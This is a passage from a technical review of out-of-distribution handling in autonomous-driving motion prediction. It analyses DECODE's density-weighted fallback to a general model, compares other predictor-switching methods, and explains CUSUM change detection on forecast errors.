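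Part of the delay comes from the implementation, which processes the domains one after another. Li and colleagues expect a large speedup from processing them together. The weights generated for a domain also stay the same once training ends, so a car could compute them in advance and keep them in memory. But it would then have to store a full set of weights for each domain, which the hypernetwork was meant to avoid.

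Developers could also add fewer domains. *Architecture of Dynamically Expandable Interactive Trajectory Predictor* describes a system that trains a new model for each task, then compares it with the existing models to decide whether to expand the set.

Li and colleagues also propose scoring only the domains that matched recent frames, since the domain seldom changes from one frame to the next, or arranging the domains in a hierarchy and searching it from the top. A short list based on recent frames would save the most time on a long motorway drive. It would be least reliable at the exit, where the car may need the roundabout model within seconds but the roundabout flow may not be on the list.

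## Bringing in the general model when no specialised model fits

DECODE always selects a specialised model, because one flow gives the highest density even when all the densities are tiny. In a scene unlike every learned domain, that flow's decoder may predict very badly. DECODE therefore mixes the selected model's prediction with the general model's, giving the general model more weight as the density falls. Li and colleagues took the mixing rule from Natural Posterior Networks, which turn a density into a number that works like a count of past observations.

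### Turning a density into a count

Counts make it easy to combine a default guess with data. Suppose the default guess is that half of all drivers leave a roundabout at the next exit, and that this guess counts as much as two observed drivers. A camera then records ten drivers, of whom eight leave. The updated estimate is (1 + 8)/(2 + 10) = 0.75. In general,

$$\chi^{\text{post}}=\frac{n^{\text{prior}}\chi^{\text{prior}}+N\chi^{\text{data}}}{n^{\text{prior}}+N},$$

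where $\chi$ is a probability and $n^{\text{prior}}$ and $N$ are the numbers of observations behind the guess and the data. Statisticians call a prior conjugate if an update changes its parameters but not its mathematical form. For the probabilities of several outcomes, the conjugate prior is the Dirichlet distribution of the evidential predictors, and the update simply adds the observed counts to its parameters.

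Traffic scenes rarely repeat exactly, so a predictor has no observed class counts for the current scene. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) uses pseudo-counts instead. For each class $c$, it multiplies $N_c$, the number of training examples of that class, by a normalizing flow's density for the class at the current features $z$, then adds a prior of 1. Itkina and Kochenderfer later adopted this evidence formula.

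Each density integrates to one, so the total evidence for a class over the whole feature space is always $N_c$. Charpentier and colleagues call this total a certainty budget. If training raises the evidence around the training examples, it must fall elsewhere. An earlier method, Prior Networks, had no such limit and needed examples of unfamiliar data during training. When the researchers used random noise as this data, the method became more confident the further an input was from the training examples.

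Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, simplified the method and extended it beyond classification. One flow now covers all the training data, and a separate decoder outputs the prediction $\chi$. The evidence is

$$n=N_H\,p(z),$$

where $N_H$ is again a budget, and the weighted average above combines $\chi$ with a fixed prior. The same formula works for classes, for measurements with Gaussian noise and for counts. In the classification tests, the prior gave every class the same probability and had an evidence of one per class. For an input with almost no density, the output is therefore close to an even split.

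Charpentier and colleagues prove that the evidence falls to zero far from the training data, when all the values of almost any input are multiplied by an ever larger factor. The proof assumes an encoder built from ReLU units, which make the network piecewise linear. It does not cover DECODE's encoder, which is a transformer. Transformer layers usually rescale their outputs, so the encoder's features may stay within bounds however extreme the scene is.

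Real shifts are also much milder. In one experiment, researchers trained a model of hourly bicycle rentals on summer data and used its evidence to recognise other data. Measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect, the model scored 100 on inputs deliberately left unscaled, but only 55 on winter, 28 on autumn and 23 on spring. An ensemble scored lower on all three seasons, at 42, 22 and 21 respectively. A new city probably resembles a new season more than it resembles unscaled inputs.

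### The general model as the default

In DECODE, the general model's prediction takes the place of the even split. The combined prediction is

$$\chi^{\text{post}}=\frac{e_0\,\chi_0+e_{m^*}\,\chi_{m^*}}{e_0+e_{m^*}},\qquad e_{m^*}=p_h(h;\omega^{(m^*)}).$$

Here $\chi_0$ is the general model's prediction and $\chi_{m^*}$ is the selected specialised model's prediction. The general model's evidence $e_0$ is a constant, which Li and colleagues describe as generally small. The specialised model's evidence $e_{m^*}$ is the density that its flow assigns to the scene.

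Suppose $e_0=10$ and a car is approaching a turn-off. The general model gives a 20% probability that the car will turn, and the specialised model gives 90%.

| Specialised evidence | Log-density | Weight of specialised model | Combined probability of a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.5 | 90% | 83% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 0 | 9% | 26% |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.1% | 20% |

The general model's prediction adds little computing time, because the specialised layer takes the general decoder's output as its input.

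When DECODE falls back on its prior, it returns the general model's prediction, which may be confident and wrong. A Natural Posterior Network instead returns an even split for an unfamiliar input, so a reader can tell that the network has no basis for a choice. DECODE has no flow that measures how familiar a scene is to the general model. It gives that model a constant evidence, $e_0 = 10$, both at a junction like thousands in its Waymo training data and when a car comes the wrong way down a motorway.

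The rule could also include more than one specialised model. Charpentier and colleagues combine several Natural Posterior Networks by adding up their evidence:

$$\chi^{\text{post}}=\frac{n^{\text{prior}}\chi^{\text{prior}}+\sum_k n_k\chi_k}{n^{\text{prior}}+\sum_k n_k}.$$

This allows several models, or none, to count as experts on an input, whereas DECODE keeps only the model with the highest density. When the log-densities differ by 25, as in the earlier example of a roundabout and a junction, the sum would give practically the same answer as keeping one model. The sum would help when two cities have similar roundabouts, because both flows may give similar densities and the choice of one model would be nearly arbitrary. However, the car would then have to run more than one specialised layer.

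### What DECODE mixes in practice

The theory covers the whole distribution over future paths, but Li and colleagues apply the update only to the probabilities of the candidate paths and leave each model's predicted positions unchanged. This is sensible because averaging the positions could give a path off the road, as at the T-junction.

DECODE then combines both models' candidate paths and removes overlapping ones with non-maximum suppression. It keeps the most probable path, discards those too close to it, and repeats this with the remaining paths until it has six.

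A simplified case has two candidates per model, equal weights for the two models and room for only two paths in the output.

| Candidate | Model's own probability | After weighting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised model: turn | 0.9 | 0.45 | Kept first |
| General model: straight on | 0.8 | 0.40 | Kept second |
| General model: turn | 0.2 | 0.10 | Discarded as an overlap |
| Specialised model: straight on | 0.1 | 0.05 | Discarded as an overlap |

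The output contains one path from each model. If the general model's version of the turn was more accurate, the car has lost it.

Because minADE ignores probabilities, the weights affect it only by changing which six paths survive.

### A test with one specialised model

Li and colleagues tested the mixing rule on DECODE after its first training phase, when its only specialised model was for roundabouts. They ran it on all three German datasets, first with the specialised model's output alone and then with the mixture at $e_0=10$. The last row below comes from their main comparison. Each cell gives minADE and minFDE in metres.

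| Predictor | Roundabouts | Motorways | Junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout model alone | 0.527 / 1.272 | 65.87 / 130.88 | 1.984 / 5.514 |
| Mixture, $e_0=10$ | 0.531 / 1.270 | 0.839 / 2.238 | 1.165 / 3.089 |
| General model alone | 0.938 / 2.292 | 0.906 / 2.320 | 1.127 / 3.054 |

The roundabout model predicts motorway traffic very poorly. Its final error is almost exactly twice its average error, as it would be if the speed error were constant. A speed error of about 22 m/s would produce both figures, so the model may be predicting roundabout speeds for motorway traffic.

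Mixing in the general model removes nearly all of this error and increases the error on roundabouts by only 0.004 m. A car that might otherwise apply a roundabout model to motorway traffic needs some such fallback. But the ablation only compares this method with having no fallback. It does not include a much simpler rule that uses the general model whenever the density is below a threshold, which might do just as well.

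Motorways are also an easy case, because their scenes look very different from roundabouts. Junctions are harder because they resemble roundabouts. In an example from Li and colleagues, this resemblance led the roundabout flow to assign fairly high evidence to a junction scene before DECODE had learned junctions. The roundabout model's error at junctions is 0.857 m higher than the general model's, and the mixture removes 96% of that difference.

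### Whether the mixture can be worse than the general model

In Li and colleagues' own results, the mixture does slightly worse than the general model at junctions. Its minADE is 1.165 m, about 3% higher than the general model's 1.127 m, and its minFDE is about 1% higher. These results contradict their conclusion, drawn from the formula, that DECODE always performs at least as well as the general model.

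The gap of 0.038 m is small, and Li and colleagues report no spread for the ablation, but it is probably more than noise. DECODE's three figures for roundabouts after the first phase, from the main test and the two ablation runs, differ by at most 0.008 m.

On motorways the mixture does better than the general model (0.839 m against 0.906 m), even though the only specialised model is very inaccurate there. DECODE's path selection may explain both results. Non-maximum suppression favours paths that differ from those already kept, so a specialised path with a low probability can still take one of the six places. That path can be closer to the true path than any the general model offered, but it can also displace a better one.

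Even without this selection step, the claim would not follow from the formula. If the general model gives the true outcome a probability $p_0(y)$, the mixture gives it at least $p_0(y)$ times the general model's weight. The loss, measured as the negative logarithm of that probability, therefore satisfies

$$-\log p^{\text{post}}(y)\;\le\;-\log p_0(y)+\log\left(1+\frac{e_{m^*}}{e_0}\right).$$

With $e_0=10$, the last term is 0.1 when the specialised evidence is 1, so the mixture is never much worse than the general model. When the evidence is 90, the term is 2.3, and the mixture can give the true outcome a probability ten times lower than the general model does. If the car in the earlier example goes straight on, the mixture gave the true outcome a probability of 17%, compared with 80% from the general model.

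The general model protects against a bad specialised prediction only if the flow gives the scene a low density. When a scene looks familiar but the specialised model is wrong, the general model has almost no influence. The feature collapse and oddly high likelihoods described earlier would both make unfamiliar scenes look familiar. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that a Natural Posterior Network trained to recognise shapes would probably miss a change of colour.

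### A density is not a count

The formula also compares two quantities in different units. The evidence in Posterior Networks is roughly the number of training examples in a unit volume around the input. DECODE uses the density alone, so its weights depend on the scale of the features, and Le Lan and Dinh's objection applies to them.

If an engineer doubles all 256 features and halves the decoder weights that read them, every specialised prediction stays the same, but the log-density falls by

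$$256\ln 2\approx 177.$$

The two models have equal weight when the log-density is $\ln 10\approx 2.3$. The change lowers a scene's log-density from 100 to −77, so a scene that would have gone entirely to the specialised model now goes entirely to the general model.

A small change in the scale of the features can shift nearly all the weight away from the specialised model. If the features of a domain were independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.23, a typical familiar scene would have a log-density of about 13, and the specialised model would get practically all the weight. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the log-density would be about −8, and the specialised model would get almost none. Real features are not independent, so these values would differ in DECODE, but the sensitivity comes from the number of features. An $e_0$ of 10 therefore works only for one encoder with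 one scale of features.

Multiplying by the number of training scenes would not solve this. For the 76,112 roundabout scenes, it would add 11.2 to the log-density, which is little beside 177. Charpentier and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in Natural Posterior Networks and no longer tied the budget to the number of examples. They found that it helped to increase $N_H$ with the number of features $H$, and they tried three values:

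$$e^{H/2},\qquad e^{H},\qquad (4\pi)^{H/2}.$$

The last budget makes the average evidence exactly 1 if the features follow a standard Gaussian. With 32 features, the most the researchers used, the three budgets range from about 9 million to about $4\times10^{17}$. The researchers chose among them by trial. For DECODE, even the smallest budget would add 128 to the log-density.

Natural Posterior Networks also train the encoder together with the flow, so the encoder can stretch or squeeze the features until the evidence has a useful size. DECODE can't make this adjustment because its encoder is frozen.

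DECODE's loss might still push the evidence towards a useful range. Like Charpentier and colleagues, Li and colleagues train with

$$L_{\text{motion}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathbb{Q}}\big[\log P(y\mid\eta)\big]-\mathbf{H}[\mathbb{Q}],$$

where $\mathbb{Q}$ is the Dirichlet distribution over the path probabilities and $\eta$ is one set of them. The entropy term $\mathbf{H}$ penalises high evidence, because more evidence makes $\mathbb{Q}$ narrower. With 64 candidate paths and plenty of evidence, each further unit of log-density lowers the entropy by about 31, whereas the flow's own loss improves by only 1. Taken literally, this would push the densities down hard and spoil the flow's fit. In Posterior Networks the entropy term has a weight of only 0.00001, which would make it too weak to affect the scale. The loss that Li and colleagues print has no such weight, so it is unclear how far training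 corrects the scale of the evidence.

### Blend or switch

The weight of the specialised model can also be written as a function of the log-density:

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\log p_h(h)-\ln e_0)}}.$$

This is an S-shaped curve centred on $\ln e_0$. With $e_0=10$, the weight rises from 10% to 90% as the log-density goes from 0.1 to 4.5. Outside this range, one model contributes over 90% of the prediction.

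Whether DECODE blends the two models or switches between them depends on how many scenes fall within that range. With independent Gaussian features, the log-density of familiar scenes has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{H/2}$. The last column gives the share of familiar scenes for which both models would have a weight of at least 10% if $e_0$ were chosen to maximise that share.

| Number of features | Fall in log-density when features double | Standard deviation of log-density | Largest share blended |
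|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 93% |
| 32 | 22 | 4.0 | 43% |
| 256 | 177 | 11.3 | 15% |

Itkina and Kochenderfer's predictor uses four features, so its evidence can change gradually from scene to scene. DECODE uses 256, which makes the same formula act as an on/off switch for at least 85% of familiar scenes. The share is probably higher for unfamiliar scenes, because their log-densities can be hundreds of units lower.

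Li and colleagues' results for different values of $e_0$ are consistent with this. The motorway error drops sharply as soon as $e_0$ rises above zero, then levels off. With $e_0=0$, the specialised model has all the weight in every scene, however low the density, while a small positive value is enough to shift the weight to the general model in any scene with negligible density. The error on roundabouts grows as $e_0$ increases further, so some roundabout scenes must have densities comparable to the values they tried. The errors can change gradually without any blending within a scene, because different scenes can switch models at different values of $e_0$.

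The published formulas do not clip or rescale the log-density. Doing either in an implementation would affect the width of the transition as much as $e_0$ affects its position.

Switching between models is a problem mainly when a scene does not clearly belong to one domain and the log-density hovers around $\ln e_0$. The predicted paths for a car entering an unusual roundabout might then come from the specialised model in one frame and the general model in the next, and a planner that reacts to each change could brake or steer unnecessarily. Dividing the log-density by a constant before computing the weight would make the transition smoother. With a divisor of 10, the weight would move between 10% and 90% over 44 units of log-density instead of 4.4.

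### Setting the general model's evidence

Li and colleagues choose $e_0$ by raising it from zero in steps and keeping the value that gives the lowest minADE on a small set of representative scenes from each domain. This adapts $e_0$ to the scale of the features, so the problem of units matters less as long as the encoder stays the same. However, it requires keeping some scenes from every domain, which DECODE otherwise avoids.

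A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on which domains the set includes. If it contained only roundabouts, the procedure would select an $e_0$ of zero over 10, since the error there was 0.527 m without the general model and 0.531 m with it. Yet without the general model, the error on motorways was 65.87 m. The procedure finds a useful value only if the set includes scenes that no specialised model covers, but the general model is mainly needed for scenes that developers have not collected.

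If the samples used to choose $e_0=10$ included motorways and junctions, the ablation does not strictly test unfamiliar domains. The effect on the results is probably small, because $e_0$ is the only number to tune and the errors on both domains level off instead of having a sharp minimum. An $e_0$ chosen on motorways could still be too low for a scenario closer to a roundabout, such as a junction with an unusual layout.

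A single $e_0$ also applies to all flows, although their densities can differ greatly. Motorway scenes vary little, so their features may be packed closely together and have high densities, while scenes from a more varied domain would have lower densities. The same constant could then be a lenient threshold for one specialised model and a strict one for another.

Developers could instead set a separate threshold $e_0$ for each flow, using only familiar scenes held back from training. For example, they could choose $e_0$ so that 1% of roundabout scenes have a density below it. Those scenes would go mainly to the general model, whose error on roundabouts is about 0.4 m higher. If those scenes were otherwise average, the overall roundabout error would rise by only about 0.004 m. This method requires no examples of unfamiliar traffic and adjusts to the scale of the features. It limits how often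 DECODE drops a specialised model unnecessarily, but not how often an unfamiliar scene has a density above the threshold.

Another option is to replace the constant with $p_0(h)$, the density under a flow fitted to the general model's Waymo scenes. This would apply the likelihood ratio described earlier to the weights, and the specialised model's weight would become

$$w=\frac{p_h(h;\omega^{(m^*)})}{p_h(h;\omega^{(m^*)})+p_0(h)}.$$

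The weight would no longer depend on the scale of the features. The general model's evidence would also fall in scenes unlike its own training data, so the car could detect scenes that are unfamiliar to both models. The car would still need a minimum density below which it trusts neither prediction, and that minimum would depend on the scale of the features.

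## Other ways to switch between predictors

DECODE chooses between its models by how familiar a scene looks, without checking whether their predictions are plausible. Other systems switch predictors when they detect signs of error, such as a predicted path that leaves the road, disagreement between networks, or poor predictions over the last few seconds. Many fall back on written traffic rules or a planning method, which depend less on the training data than a second neural network would.

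### Four triggers for the same switch

*On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021) compared four triggers for switching between the same two predictors. One predictor was a neural network. The other assumed that drivers plan their movements. It learned from recordings how much drivers care about factors such as speed, smoothness and distance to other cars, then searched for the path that best fitted those preferences. Both predicted three seconds ahead and were given each car's route, so neither had to guess which exit the car would take.

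| Trigger | Input | What it learns | When it switches to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Scene | Five copies of the neural predictor | Their final positions differ too much |
| Discriminator | Past movement only | To tell recorded tracks from artificial ones | The tracks look artificial |
| Error classifier | Scene and predicted path | To recognise predictions with unusually large errors | The prediction looks bad |
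| Online check | Predicted path and what the car then did | Only a threshold | The observed movement was improbable |

The classifier's training labels came from the neural network's errors. A prediction counted as bad if its error was more than two standard deviations above the average for the training data.

Sun and colleagues then changed the test scenes by adding roundabout exits that were missing from the training data, using new maps, or adding noise to the tracks. The table gives the average error in metres. They did not report the discriminator's results for new maps.

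| Method | New exits | New maps | Noisy tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network only | 2.96 | 1.69 | 7.09 |
| Planner only | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 1.27 | 0.94 | 2.27 |
| Discriminator | 0.91 | | 1.46 |
| Error classifier | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| Online check after 0.5 s | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.52 |
| Online check after 3 s | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The three-second check can only be made after the whole predicted period is over, so a car could not use it in time. It shows roughly how well a perfect choice between the two predictors would do, and the error classifier came closest to that performance. The classifier also kept most of the neural network's advantage in familiar scenes. In the test with new exits, its error in familiar scenes was 0.54 m, compared with 0.53 m for the network and 0.72 m for the planner.

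Switching with a trigger did not always help on the shifted scenes. When the tracks were noisy, using the planner throughout worked slightly better than switching with the classifier and much better than switching with the other triggers that a car could use in time.

The share of correct decisions doesn't reflect most of these differences, because failing to catch a bad prediction counts as one mistake whether that prediction is off by two metres or ten. With new exits, the ensemble, discriminator and classifier were right in 83%, 85% and 85% of cases, but their average errors ranged from 1.27 m to 0.68 m.

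The ensemble did badly because its members often agreed on the same wrong path. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training method leads the members to similar solutions. They also found that the results depended heavily on how they measured disagreement, so a better measure might have narrowed the gap.

The classifier's success is more surprising, because it was never trained on shifted scenes. The researchers' explanation is that the training data already contained enough failures, such as predictions that a car would drive on when it had stopped at a stop sign. The classifier could use these failures to learn general signs of a bad prediction, such as a path that leaves the road. It would probably miss a wrong prediction that looks plausible.

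### A router trained alongside the predictor

The error classifier estimates whether the neural prediction is bad, but not whether the alternative is better. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* compares the two directly. Its router, a network built on the predictor's encoder, gives each predicted path $\hat y$ in a scene $s$ a score $R(s,\hat y)$, and the system uses the path with the higher score. The fallback prediction is simply that the car keeps its current velocity.

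During training, the true path shows which of the two predictions was closer, and the router learns from the loss

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(R(s,\hat y_{\text{better}})-R(s,\hat y_{\text{worse}})\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

If the better path scores 2 and the worse one 0.5, the loss is 0.20. With the scores reversed it is 1.70. (The paper describes $\sigma$ as a ReLU, but that would make the loss infinite whenever the router got a pair in the wrong order. The method it cites, from training language models on human feedback, uses the function above.)

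The router trains at the same time as the predictor, so its examples include the predictor's poor early attempts. This gives the router many more failures to learn from than a finished predictor would produce. The paper also argues that recognising a good path in an unfamiliar scene is easier than generating one.

In the tests, Motion Transformer, the predictor DECODE also builds on, was trained on one dataset and tested on another. The table gives minADE in metres.

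| Method | Waymo to Argoverse | Argoverse to Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the test dataset | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Network trained on the other dataset | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Switch on ensemble variance | 4.19 | 6.15 |
| Learned router | 3.05 | 4.41 |

The router beat both of its predictors in both directions. On Argoverse it cut the network's error by 56%, but most of that reduction came from the fallback, since constant velocity alone was only 7% worse than the router. The Waymo result is better evidence that the router selects well between predictors, because it improved on the network by 12% even though the fallback was worse than the network on average.

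The network's performance drops much more on new data in this test than on the *Shifts* benchmark, where minADE rose by only about 30%, so the test may exaggerate how often a car would be better off assuming constant velocity. Even with the router, the error on Argoverse was seven times that of a network trained on Argoverse, because a router can only choose between the predictions it receives. When all the test scenes were familiar, adding the router made the predictions slightly worse.

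The ensemble trigger switched to constant velocity when the variance of three Motion Transformers exceeded a threshold. In both directions, it did worse than the better predictor alone. Choosing constant velocity at random in about 74% of cases would have given an expected error of 4.20 m on Argoverse and 6.17 m on Waymo, almost the same as the ensemble's. The variance therefore seems to have contained little information about which prediction to trust. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' result, though both studies tested small ensembles with simple measures of disagreement.

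### Learning from errors or measuring novelty

A router trained on the predictors' errors is trained for the right task, choosing the better prediction. It can reject an implausible path at a familiar junction, where a density model of the scene would never flag a problem. It can also keep the neural prediction for a car driving straight down an empty road in a new city.

This approach is difficult because the router must itself work in unfamiliar scenes. Wang and colleagues say this kind of training often makes the unrealistic assumption that failures in the training data represent those the car will meet later. The router also shares the predictor's encoder, so feature collapse could cause it to miss the wrong-way driver.

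A density model can be trained without examples of failure, but it measures only novelty. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the discriminator is the method most similar to a density model, and it did worse than the error classifier. However, this was not a fair test of DECODE's method, because the discriminator received only past movement and no map.

*RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) keeps the density but uses traffic rules as the fallback. The rules come from a predictor that *Multi-Predictor Fusion* (Veer, Sharma and Pavone, 2023) introduced. This predictor ranks candidate paths by a list of rules in order of importance, with avoiding collisions first. Each rule a path satisfies earns more points than all the less important rules together, so a path that breaks the speed limit to avoid a crash ranks above one that obeys the limit and crashes. A softmax turns the points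 into probabilities.

RuleFuser treats these probabilities as if they came from earlier observations, and a normalizing flow adds evidence from the training data:

$$\alpha_k=N_{\text{prior}}\,p_k+N\,p_\psi(z_k).$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of candidate $k$ under the rules, and $N_{\text{prior}}$ sets the weight given to the rules. $N$ is the number of training scenes, and $p_\psi(z_k)$ is the flow's density for the features of the scene and the candidate together. A path's final probability is its share of the total. Unlike DECODE's formula, this one can give more weight to the network for one path and to the rules for another in the same scene.

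Suppose the rules give two paths probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with $N_{\text{prior}}=100$, and the flow adds evidence of 100 and 900. The second path then gets a probability of 83%. In an unfamiliar scene, it would get only 17% if the evidence fell to a hundredth of these values, but still 72% if the evidence fell to a third.

When Patrikar and colleagues trained the system in Boston and tested it in Singapore, the evidence fell to about a third. When they trained it in Singapore and tested it in Boston, the evidence fell by only a fifth. A small average drop is not necessarily a fault, because many scenes in a new city are ordinary, but the handover to the rules was only partial.

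RuleFuser is mainly a planner for the self-driving car. In Singapore, 0.34% of its plans would have hit another road user, compared with 0.59% for the neural planner and 0.36% for the rules alone. Mixing the two planners according to the density also balanced safety and human-like driving better than mixing them in fixed proportions.

As a motion predictor it was less useful. The share of top predictions that left the road in Singapore fell from 0.90% to 0.51%, but the average error rose slightly, from 0.88 m to 0.92 m. The rules alone had an error of 1.21 m. They were less accurate than the neural predictor, even in a city it had never trained on, because they could not infer where each driver wanted to go. Detecting unfamiliar scenes can't improve accuracy if the fallback is no better in those scenes, even when the detection is perfect. Sun and colleagues gave both of their predictors each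 driver's intended destination, which may be a large part of why their planner performed so well.

### Checking a path against rules

Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, object to switching based on novelty or uncertainty, because methods that do so tend to assume that a network is reliable in some situations and unreliable in others. Their system, also a planner, checks the risk of each path that the network proposes. Written rules assign risk to places around the car, such as the area near an emergency vehicle or a junction where the car must give way. If the path is too risky, a second planner takes over and searches for a safer one.

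In simulated scenarios where another vehicle ran a red light, this cut collisions by 89% compared with the network alone. The simulator supplied some information about other vehicles, including their true speeds and lanes, so results with real sensors could be worse. The trigger has no learned part that could fail in a new city, but it covers only the dangers its rules describe.

The method would need changes to work for motion prediction, because a prediction that another driver will run a red light may be correct, even though a plan to run one is nearly always bad.

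The fallback can also be a learned planner instead of rules. *SAH-Drive* (2025) combines a rule-based planner with a learned one, and used the learned planner 6.70% of the time in a regular scenario and 43.33% in a rare one. Rules may be enough for routine driving but too rigid for an unusual manoeuvre.

### Weights based on recent performance

Veer and colleagues originally combined their rule-based predictor with a neural network by tracking which had recently done better for each vehicle. The weight $b$ of the neural network starts at 0.5. Every half second, the system compares the vehicle's new position with both forecasts and updates the weight:

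$$r=\frac{b\,\Gamma_{\text{net}}}{(1-b)\,\Gamma_{\text{rule}}},\qquad b_{\text{new}}=(1-\gamma)\frac{r^{\eta}}{1+r^{\eta}}+0.5\,\gamma.$$

$\Gamma$ measures how well a forecast matched the new position, $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, and $\gamma$ pulls the weight back towards 0.5 in case the driver's behaviour changes. The system then draws 20 paths from the two predictors in proportion to their weights.

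With the published settings of $\eta=\gamma=0.1$, the weights barely change. If the network's forecast fits ten times better, its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.55, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating would raise it to 0.91. Even if the forecast keeps fitting ten times better at every step, the network's weight levels off at about 0.56, because the exponent $\eta$ also reduces the influence of evidence from earlier steps.

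The reported weights show the same thing. The rule-based predictor's average weight was 0.53 or 0.54 on all three test datasets, with a standard deviation of at most 0.06. A fixed blend with those average weights would have had a mean error of 2.09 m on nuScenes and 2.55 m on Lyft, another driving dataset, the same as the adaptive system. The adaptive system did slightly better only on nuPlan, with a mean error of 1.95 m against 2.00 m for the fixed blend.

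On nuScenes, the mixture still reduced the error of the best of 20 paths to 0.54 m, compared with 0.81 m for the network and 0.95 m for the rules. Veer and colleagues attribute this to the system's quick response when one predictor gets worse, but the weights were so close to even that the greater variety of paths is a more likely explanation.

Neural networks can complement each other too. In *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction*, Thuremella, Yang and colleagues (2025) averaged the most confident paths of three published networks, weighted by confidence, and got an error about 10% lower than the best network's. For each network, about a third of its hardest 10% of scenes were not among the hardest 10% for either of the others. But averaging positions can produce an off-road path at a T-junction.

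In *Online Aggregation of Trajectory Predictors*, Tong, Sharma and colleagues (2025) let the weights change much more. They trained one network each on data from Boston, Singapore and Las Vegas, then shifted weight towards the networks that gave the true next positions the highest probability. In Pittsburgh, the weights settled on the Boston network. The combined predictions were better than any single network's and close to those of a network trained in Pittsburgh. On the Lyft dataset, where all three networks did poorly, a version that included the rule-based predictor soon gave it almost all the weight.

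The weights also adapted when the researchers changed the city three times without signalling the changes to the system. But the method learns which predictor suits a place rather than a particular scene. In that test, an observation took about 6,900 steps to lose half its influence, so a single car driving the wrong way down a motorway would hardly affect the weights.

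## Warning signs in motion already observed

Tong and colleagues compared each forecast with what the road users then did to choose between predictors. The same comparison can show that a predictor has become unreliable, even when the car has no other predictor to switch to. A single bad forecast is weak evidence, because every predictor sometimes misses an ordinary lane change, but a run of bad forecasts is hard to explain by chance. Quickest change detection, a branch of statistics, provides rules for deciding when such a run justifies an alarm.

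### Adding up the evidence

Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied these rules to motion prediction. They measure the distance between each forecast and the true path, which gives a sequence of errors $\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2,\dots$ In familiar traffic, the errors follow a density $f$ that developers can estimate from recordings. When the car enters unfamiliar traffic, the errors start to follow another density $g$. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, keeps a running total,

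$$W_t=\max\left(0,\;W_{t-1}+\log\frac{g(\epsilon_t)}{f(\epsilon_t)}\right),\qquad W_0=0,$$

and raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. An error that is more probable under $g$ than under $f$ raises the total, and any other error lowers it. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long uneventful drive does not build up a negative balance that would delay a later alarm.

Suppose familiar errors have a mean of 1 m, unfamiliar errors have a mean of 2 m, and both are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The log-likelihood ratio of unfamiliar to familiar is then $4(\epsilon_t-1.5)$. In this run the threshold is 7 and the traffic changes after step 4.

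| Step | Error (m) | Log-ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 (alarm) |

A rule that flagged every error above 1.8 m would have raised a false alarm at step 2. CUSUM raises no alarm there, and the next ordinary error brings its total back to zero, but it detects the real change only at the fifth error after it.

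The threshold controls this trade-off. With $b=|\log\alpha|$, the rate of false alarms per step is at most $\alpha$, and for small $\alpha$ the average delay is roughly

$$\frac{|\log\alpha|}{D_{KL}(g,f)},$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is the average amount that each error adds to the total after the change. It is 2 in the example, so a threshold of 7 gives a delay of about 3.5 steps. The same threshold guarantees an average of at least $e^7$, or about 1,100, steps between false alarms. For a car that makes ten forecasts per second, that is less than two minutes. One false alarm in ten hours would require a threshold of 12.8, but the delay would rise only to 6.4 steps.

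Reducing false alarms therefore adds little delay if the change is large. If the mean error rose by only 0.25 m, the divergence would be 0.125 and the same threshold would delay detection by about 100 steps, or ten seconds.

These formulas assume that the errors are independent. But successive forecasts for one car cover mostly the same seconds, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. If the errors happen to be large for a few seconds, the total can rise faster than the formulas predict.

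### Errors that arrive late

A car can compute a forecast's error only after the predicted moment has passed. Guo and colleagues forecast 6 steps ahead on ApolloScape (Chinese city traffic), 12 on nuScenes and 25 on NGSIM (US motorways). Their delays count positions in the sequence of average errors, which leaves out the wait for each forecast period to end. Including that wait would turn a 3-step delay on ApolloScape into 9 steps.

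A car could shorten the wait by checking only the beginning of each forecast. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, a check after half a second caught most of the worst predictions. But errors over half a second are small, so $f$ and $g$ would overlap more and the detector would need more error measurements. Either way, the monitor cannot help with the first forecast in an unfamiliar scene.

### Detection delays on altered tracks

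Guo and colleagues altered tracks from the three datasets so that they would know when each change began. They used a method designed to make predictors fail, shifting one observed position of a car slightly, within physical limits. The average error of their two predictors, GRIP++ and FQA, rose by about 149%. In one run on ApolloScape, the alteration began at step 490 and the total passed a threshold of 7 at step 504.

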